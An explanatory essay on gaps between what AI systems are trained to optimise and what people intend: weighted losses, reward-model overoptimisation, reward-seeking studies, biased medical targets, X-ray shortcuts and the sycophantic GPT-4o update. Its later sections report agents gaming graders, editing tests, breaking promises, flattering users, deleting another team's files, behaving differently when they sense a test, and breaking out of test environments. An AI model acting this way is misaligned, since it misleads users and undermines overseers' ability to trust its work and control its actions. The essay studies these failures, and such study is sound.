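A missed case of pneumonia can kill, while a false alarm leads to some worry and another test, so a hospital might regard a miss as 99 times as bad. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on chest X-rays with a loss that matched this preference by counting pneumonia cases 99 times as heavily, and found that the weighting made the model worse by the hospital's own measure.

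The researchers trained the same kind of network in two ways. The first gave the cross-entropy on every pneumonia image 99 times the weight of the other classes. The second used ordinary cross-entropy, then adjusted the trained model's probabilities to reflect how serious each kind of error was. On test images, the adjusted model had the lower *weighted* loss after every pass through the data, in all five runs.

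The researchers repeated the comparison for three other lung and heart conditions, and for image classifiers on CIFAR, where they gave the extra weight to the hardest class. The decision score in the table counts only correct answers, and those for the emphasised class count 99 times as much. Each figure is an average over five runs, taken at the best point in training.

| Emphasised class | Weighted loss, weighted training | Weighted loss, adjusted afterwards | Decision score, weighted training | Decision score, adjusted afterwards |
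|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple trees (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

The adjusted model has the lower average loss in every row, though for infiltration (cloudy patches in the lung) the difference is so small that the two methods' runs overlap. Decisions changed much less than loss did. For cats, the loss fell by 27% but the decision score hardly changed, because a better probability changes the decision only when it crosses the threshold between two answers.

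Earlier researchers had mostly expected the choice to make little difference. Autor and colleagues cite a 2001 conjecture to that effect and a 2022 comparison, which concluded that costs must enter the decision somewhere but that it matters less at which stage they enter.

### Why the weighted loss did worse

This failure is not a case of misspecification, since the weighted loss was both the training loss and the measure of success. Nor do the two methods aim at different answers. If an X-ray justifies a probability q of pneumonia, the output that minimises the expected weighted loss is

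99q / (99q + 1 − q)

The adjustment applies this same formula to the unweighted model's output, so both methods would give identical predictions with a model that had learned everything the X-rays could reveal.

Autor and colleagues explain the difference by separating two tasks. The first is choosing an output given the information the model has extracted from an X-ray, and the weighting is right for this task. The second is learning the features that distinguish one X-ray from another. Training does this by following the gradient of the same loss, and the weighting can flatten that gradient. At q = 10% the best weighted output is already 0.92, and at 50% it is 0.99, so distinguishing a 10% case from a 50% case barely changes what the model should output.

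How much a loss favours learning to split one group of patients into two depends on how far that split lowers the loss. The table gives two such splits, and the weights in each column add up to 1.

| What the model learns | Fall in unweighted loss | Fall in weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 50% are really half at 20% and half at 80% | 0.0964 | 0.0041 |
| Patients at 1% are really half at 0.2% and half at 1.8% | 0.0019 | 0.0020 |

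The upper split is worth about fifty times as much as the lower one under the unweighted loss, but only twice as much under the weighted loss. Multiplying all the weights by a constant would not restore the original ratio, because it would scale both entries in the column equally.

The lower row fits this explanation poorly. Only 0.3% of the training images showed pneumonia, so most X-rays probably belong at the low end, where the weighting does no harm and may help. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting strengthens the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities. Their experiments compare final losses and do not measure how much the network learned in each range.

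A simpler possibility is statistical noise. Among 10,000 images, about 30 would show pneumonia, and a weight of 99 gives those 30 nearly a quarter of the total weight. An average with such uneven weights is roughly as noisy as an unweighted average over 550 images. That noise would raise the weighted model's estimation error, whatever the shape of the loss.

Autor and colleagues consider an explanation of this type and reject it, because the weighted model scored better than the unweighted model when they left the unweighted model's predictions unadjusted. That comparison doesn't settle the matter, because unadjusted predictions are estimates of the true probability, and the weighted measure gives better scores to inflated ones. The unweighted model would therefore score badly however well it had learned.

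The practical advice is sound even if the explanation is incomplete. If the hospital later decides that the ratio should be 20 to 1, it can also change the adjustment without retraining the network.

Weighting during training may still be the better choice in some settings. It works better than ignoring that some errors matter more than others, so it helps when a system outputs only a label and nobody can adjust its probabilities. Autor and colleagues suggest that it could also be best when the early stages of learning are very easy. A model too small to get every probability right must give up accuracy on some cases to gain it on others, and weights can direct it to the cases that matter. The experiments used large networks on standard image datasets, so they do not test models with this limitation.

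### Optimising against a learned judge

Developers of language models cannot define a helpful answer or a good summary with a ratio, as a hospital can with its priorities, so they rely on reward models learned from people's judgements.

People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score, and its loss on the pair is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the preferred answer's score minus the other's. This is the log loss again, with m as the margin. If the preferred answer scores 3 and the other scores 1, the loss is 0.13. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 2.13.

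The developers then optimise the language model against these scores in one of two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In both cases the optimisation itself causes a distribution shift, because it moves the answers away from those that people compared, which are the only ones on which anyone has checked the reward model.

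To see what this does to quality, an experimenter needs to measure quality thousands of times, which is expensive with people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model as a substitute for people:

1. The large "gold" model picks the better answer in each pair.
2. Smaller proxy reward models train on those choices.
3. The researchers optimise a language model against a proxy.
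4. The gold model scores the resulting answers.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. The researchers measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, and fitted these curves, which start from zero for the original model:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

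Here α sets how steep the early gain is and β how quickly it turns into a loss. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, values chosen for illustration, the curve for reinforcement learning gives:

| KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 1.79 |
| 100 | 0.79 |
| 200 | −0.84 |

The gold score peaks at ln d = α/β − 1, which here means a KL divergence of about 20. Under this formula, whatever the coefficients, the score returns to its starting level at a KL divergence e² (about 7.4) times as large as at the peak, which is 148 in this example.

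For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, d is 2 and the divergence is 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers.

In one set of experiments, Gao and colleagues varied only the size of the reward model, keeping the language model at 1.2 billion parameters and the preference data at 90,000 examples. For reinforcement learning they could use the same α for every size, so all of the improvement from a larger reward model came from a smaller β. The peak is very sensitive to β. Lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 in the example moves the peak from a divergence of 20 to 106 and raises its height from 1.79 to 3.09.

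The fitted curves let the researchers predict the peak gold score for different sizes of reward model. A developer without a gold model cannot use them in the same way, because fitting β requires measurements of true quality. The proxy's score does not show where the peak is, since it was still growing roughly in proportion to d by the end of optimisation.

The experiment also does not show how closely the gold model resembles a person. Its scores are consistent, do not vary with fatigue and do not draw on the user's private knowledge of what they needed. If both models score confident prose too highly, for example, optimisation will produce more of it without lowering the gold score. The measured decline therefore reflects only errors that the proxy does not share with the gold model.

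### Later tests and remedies

Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Rafailov and colleagues tested such methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), using GPT-4's judgements of which answer was better in place of a gold score. The share of comparisons that the trained model won still rose and then fell, even though there was no learned score to exploit.

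The logarithmic curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the square root of the divergence, fitted about equally well. The data support a rise and fall that depends on d, and are too coarse to show that the logarithmic curve is better.

The models overdid length, among other things. Smaller models, and models that had to stay close to the original, relied more on simple features such as length. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. Correcting one known error in a proxy is evidently not enough, since optimisation can lead a model to exploit another.

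*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the inverted U as established and examines how much achievable performance is lost to it. It notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect, so a developer cannot use their curves to decide whether to spend money on more comparisons or on a larger reward model.

It also lists two types of remedy that can reduce the damage, pessimistic adjustments and robust ensembles. Both lower an answer's score when the reward model is unsure about it. Suppose three reward models, trained separately, give one answer the scores 4, 4 and 4 and another the scores 9, 3 and 2. The second answer has the higher average, 4.67 against 4. If each answer is judged by its lowest score instead, the first wins, 4 against 2. The lowest score is used because a 9 from only one model is probably a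 mistake.

This works to the extent that the models make different mistakes. If all three score long answers too highly because the people who compared the answers overrated them, the scores agree and the ensemble misses the error. Pessimism can also penalise excellent answers that are unusual, because the models' scores tend to differ on those too.

### Whose wishes a trained model follows

In reinforcement learning on programming and mathematics, an automatic grader often replaces the reward model, for instance by running tests on the code. A model can earn high reward by doing what the user wants, or by learning what the grader checks and producing that. As long as the grader checks the right things, both approaches lead to the same behaviour and the same reward.

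*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, presents a way to measure reward-seeking. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This definition requires only that changing the belief changes the behaviour, so it can be used without settling the dispute over whether a trained model has low loss or high reward as a goal.

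To change the belief, they trained copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents said that OpenAI's grader rewards a certain style of code and that users prefer the opposite, while another copy's documents said the reverse. Each copy was trained on about 20 million tokens. The documents described what each party preferred but never how AI models responded, so that the copies could not just imitate a described behaviour.

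The two parties' preferences must conflict. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and models inferred that the others shared it. A model that switched style might then have been trying to please the users.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but capable models often recognise such a prompt as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 submitted the code that users were said to like because it thought the contrast between their preference and the grader's was a trap.

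The measure is the gap between the two copies. If a copy uses a style at rate a when the grader favours it, and the other copy uses it at rate b when the grader opposes it, the gap in log-odds is

ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(b / (1 − b))

A positive gap means that behaviour follows the grader.

Højmark and colleagues first tried this on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attributed this to weak training and the original model's leanings.

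They then examined four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. For each checkpoint, they trained 36 copies, covering three neutral style questions (such as single or double quotation marks) and every pairing of four parties: grader, users, leadership and European law. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the later models had not simply become more likely to act on any document they had read. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two.

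Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but the job then turns out to require it. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Documents say the reverse | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
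| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Before it read any documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise at close to the 87% rate. Documents saying that the company's leadership demanded honesty made little difference. After reading that the grader demanded honesty, it kept the promise nine times in ten. In one hand-picked transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treats every broken promise as a failure, reasoned that its responses are usually graded on whether the tests pass, then made the promise and broke it. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, produced a similar pattern.

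Models that had learned to cheat were even more sensitive. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that passed programming tests by editing the test files. On one question of style, its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the same training raised the gap only from 2 points to 15. None of the invented documents mentioned editing tests, which suggests that the training had taught the models something broader than that one way of cheating.

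Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has an internal representation of its grader, and that suppressing this representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

The main result comes from one run of one model, and the tests used short tasks and copies of the model that the researchers had altered by fine-tuning. They checked whether later checkpoints absorbed the documents better or reasoned for longer, and concluded that neither explained the trend. But the control pairings that support this conclusion come from the style questions, and the honesty test paired only the grader with leadership. The checkpoints also had no safety training, so the 87% is not an estimate of how often the released o3 would break a promise.

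vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatic graders, and did not find the effect. Reward-seeking may depend on the details of a training run, or the measurement may have failed. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and fine-tuning many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret. Further runs on models with known tendencies would help to distinguish between these explanations.

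### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

The usual remedy for a model that learns the wrong rule is more varied training. Moving the coin in some of CoinRun's training levels worked because an agent that ran to the end of those levels instead of to the coin lost reward. This remedy doesn't work on a reward-seeking model, because no training example gives it less reward than it would get by doing what the developer intended. Both strategies receive the same reward when the grader's verdict matches the developer's intention, and training favours following the grader when they differ.

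Arguments about which traits training favours have been mostly qualitative. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues set out a framework for testing them. Their Trait Selection Decomposition quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and they checked it on several training pipelines. One hypothesis, from an earlier toy model called *Physics of RL*, is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, so adding variety might make the problem worse.

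To see why, suppose training consists of 100,000 successful attempts, spread evenly across a number of environments. In 99% of these attempts, the model uses a strategy that works only in the current environment, and in the other 1% it infers what the grader rewards. Each success strengthens whichever strategy produced it.

| Number of environments | Successes that strengthen each local habit | Successes that strengthen reward-seeking |
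|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9,900 | 1,000 |
| 99 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 99 | 1,000 |

With 10 environments, the habits' lead over the general strategy grows, while with 1,000 it shrinks for every habit. If the model started out reasoning about the grader in only 0.1% of attempts, the break-even point would be 999 environments instead of 99. *Physics of RL* finds a similar trade-off, in which enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, however unlikely it was at the start.

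The counting assumes that success in one environment strengthens the general strategy in all the others, while habits do not carry over. In real training, both carry over partly, and the answer depends on how much each does. For example, the habit "run the tests before submitting" carries over to thousands of programming tasks and requires no reasoning about a grader.

Doing what the user asked for is a general strategy, like reward-seeking, so variety in the training tasks strengthens both. Reward-seeking has an advantage only when the grader rewards something other than what the user asked for. If the grader accepts a cheat in 2% of tasks, reward-seeking gains a little in those tasks and loses nothing in the rest. On this argument, removing grader errors does more good than reducing variety, which would bring back the narrow habits that variety was meant to prevent.

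Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is one of a family of motivations that training could favour, because any aim that produces the reinforced behaviour can earn the same reward. It says it is far from certain that any of them will arise, and suggests inoculation prompting to help the intended motivations compete. This technique tells the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable in this setting, so that a rewarded exploit no longer teaches it to go against instructions. According to Højmark and colleagues, the technique partly works, but models trained with it can still generalise in undesirable ways.

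## Observations of systems trained on real-world data and in public use

An experiment that changes only the training signal can show what causes a failure, but not whether the failure also happens when nobody is trying to produce it. Evidence on the second question comes from a health-care algorithm, a set of X-ray classifiers, a ChatGPT update and the AI agents of late 2026.

### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

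US health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex medical needs. Places are limited, so many systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. The algorithm that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019 predicted each patient's future medical costs, and health systems used the prediction as a measure of need.

Cost is a poor guide to need when access to care is unequal. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) explains that white patients were more likely to seek treatment than equally sick Black patients, and so cost more. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $3,000 of care a year for patients with good access and $2,000 for patients with poor access. Even with perfect cost predictions, a programme that enrols everyone with a predicted cost of at least $12,000 would admit patients with good access once they had four conditions,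 but patients with poor access only once they had six.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the gap by comparing the algorithm's scores with records of patients' illnesses. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. In a simulation that removed the difference in illness between Black and white patients with the same score, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* instead presents this rise as the effect of replacing cost as the target.

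Changing the target had a smaller but still large effect. The researchers trained new predictors on the same data with different targets. Among the patients ranked highest, 14.1% were Black when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Since only the target differed, this is firm evidence that the choice of target caused much of the disparity. Even the better target is a proxy, because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer recorded diagnoses.

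The error in predicting cost did not reveal the problem. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025), the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a measure. That is true of a check against spending or use of services, but a check against illness, split by race, exposed the problem.

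More accurate predictions of cost can make the choice of patients worse. In the example with $3,000 per condition for patients with good access and $2,000 for those with poor access, suppose the two groups are equally common and the model's only input is the number of conditions. It predicts $2,500 per condition, which is wrong for everyone but ranks patients by need. Adding each patient's level of access as an input removes the error, but the model then ranks a patient with five conditions and poor access ($10,000) below one with four conditions and good access ($12,000).

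The study is several years old, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) notes that it covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, so the gap may be larger or smaller elsewhere. Later researchers have looked for ways to detect a biased target before anyone uses the model. The 2025 work on racial biases tested a tool called AEquity on 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, and reports that this sample was enough to identify which of three targets would produce the least bias.

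### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

The cost predictor was trained on the wrong target, but a model trained on the right target can still rely on a shortcut. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays, using cross-entropy and SGD with momentum. The training images came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They used a third set, from Indiana, only for testing.

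The table gives each model's AUC, which is the chance that it scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5. None of the test images appeared in training.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

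The model trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on their pooled images, but within each hospital it did about as well as the model trained only on that hospital's images. Much of its apparent skill came from telling the hospitals apart. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of NIH's, so ranking images by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. A network trained to identify the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of images from these two sources, partly by detecting the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image. Most regions of an NIH image were enough to identify its source even without the token.

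This shortcut lowers cross-entropy. Predicting the overall pneumonia rate, about 10%, for every X-ray would give a loss of 0.33. Predicting each hospital's own rate instead would lower the loss to 0.22, without using any information from the lungs. As with the grass in the cow photographs, testing on held-out images from the same hospitals would not reveal the shortcut.

Zech and colleagues then tested the explanation by choosing 10,000 patients from each source, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while varying the difference in rates between the hospitals.

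| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, pooled test images | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The models did better on pooled images when the difference between the hospitals was larger, which is strong evidence that they exploited the difference. The evidence that this made them worse at a new hospital is weaker, because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia. The 95% confidence intervals for the lowest Indiana score (0.552 to 0.730) and the balanced model's Indiana score (0.645 to 0.819) overlap.

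In the original comparison, the model trained on both sources had the highest score at Indiana. Its fall from 0.931 to 0.815 therefore mostly indicates that 0.931 was inflated. A hospital that bought the model because of that score would get worse performance than it expected, even though the alternatives were no better. Other differences between the sites may also have affected the scores. Most Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana images came from outpatients. Mount Sinai images were also labelled as showing pneumonia when a radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility.

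Any loss that rewards accurate predictions on the pooled images would favour using the hospital as a clue, so the problem is not specific to cross-entropy. Balancing the data removed the advantage without changing the loss. Testing at other hospitals can still miss a shortcut. Zech and colleagues mention that many X-rays of collapsed lungs show the chest tube used to treat them. A model that detects the tube could do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients.

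These networks are old, with about 7 million weights and input images shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, but more recent studies have found similar drops. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a COVID-19 classifier's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a later set of X-rays from the *same* institution. The drop was much smaller in *Diagnosis and detection of pneumonia using weak-label based on X-ray images* (2023), a study of several medical centres, where the model's AUC was 0.995 on the first group of patients and 0.984 on a second. A high score on a second group is reassuring only to the extent that this group lacks the shortcuts available in the first.

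### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to please users at the expense of good advice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

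GPT-4o's last training stage was reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. An update to the model added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, which probably made the sycophancy worse.

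Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but changes that are harmless individually can be harmful in combination. For example, suppose a candid answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. The total reward is a weighted average of the two scores.

| Weight on the main signal | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
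| 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

If three changes each lower the weight by 0.05, testing any one alone gives the middle row, where candour still scores higher. Applying all three gives the bottom row, where training pushes the model towards flattery.

Before release, the update had done well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

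The user trial was a weak check on the new reward because the two shared a source of error. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model trained to earn good ratings would tend to pass even if its advice had not improved. The gold model in the overoptimisation experiments had the same weakness.

OpenAI's account gives no measurement of how much more sycophantic the model became. The cause is also uncertain. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, while the fuller account says only that each change "may have played a part". Besides the ratings signal, the update included changes to memory and more recent data. Restoring the old model removed all of these at once, so the recovery does not show which one was responsible. To test the ratings signal, OpenAI would have to retrain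 the model without it and keep everything else the same. The ratings are a plausible contributor, and OpenAI knows its own training better than any outsider, but this is the company's own diagnosis, made within a week of the event.

### Cheating by current agents

AI agents carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a command line or a web browser. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning. According to NIST, the US standards agency, this training can converge on unintended solutions that earn a high reward, which is known as reward hacking.

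On 1 December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One of the tracker's benchmarks measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted 9,100 megabytes of files that another team was still using.

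| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. For example, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be noise. An average can hide a concentrated problem, since a model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would score 0.8%. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but according to Faisal, it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

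The rates describe behaviour but do not identify what in training produced it. The developers have not published the rewards they used, and an agent may break a rule because it learned in training that graders miss such violations, because it misread the instructions, or because it was careless. The agent that deleted another team's files could have done so for any of these reasons. A low rate is also ambiguous. The work on reward-seeking found that capable models often recognise an artificial prompt as a test, and they may behave better when they do.

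*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, gives some indirect evidence about causes from a different set of tests. Models had to find a hidden string by hacking a simulated system within set rules. All five models tried to cheat, at rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. 茄子 (2026) lists all the rates in *最新安全评估报告*. These rates are probably too low, because the automated monitor that flagged cheating may have missed some.

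AISI found no clear trend in cheating with capability and inferred that training techniques strongly influence cheating. That is a reasonable guess, but five models from two companies are too few to establish it. The OpenAI models GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol differ by only 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models and found rates of cheating from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The closest evidence to a controlled comparison comes from two of these models, R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek built from the same pretrained model. R1-Zero cheated much more often on identical tasks. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero further by reinforcement learning alone, mostly with automatic graders, while V3 also learned from examples of good answers. This suggests that post-training caused the difference, but it doesn't show whether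 the graders encouraged cheating or the examples discouraged it.

Cheating can have effects outside a test. A configuration error made one AISI task impossible, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

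Evidence from everyday use is much less precise. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. An automatic classifier labelled 6.0% of them as reward hacking and 9.1% as sycophancy. Nobody has verified the reports or knows how many sessions were uneventful, so these percentages are shares of the reports, not rates of misbehaviour.

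### Tracing a gap to its source

The two medical studies come closest to controlled experiments like the weighted-loss experiment, because the researchers had the training data and could change one thing at a time. Obermeyer and colleagues changed the target, and Zech and colleagues changed the pneumonia rates. Outsiders cannot do this for ChatGPT or most commercial agents because they lack the reward signals and intermediate checkpoints. The tests on o3 were possible only with OpenAI's cooperation.

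Public cases also give a poor idea of how common such gaps are, because each became known only after someone checked performance on the intended task separately from the quantity being optimised. Obermeyer and colleagues had records of illness as well as cost, and Zech and colleagues had X-rays from a third source. ChatGPT had so many users that the change in its behaviour was obvious within days. Advice that was slightly worse in a way users liked could have gone unnoticed for much longer.
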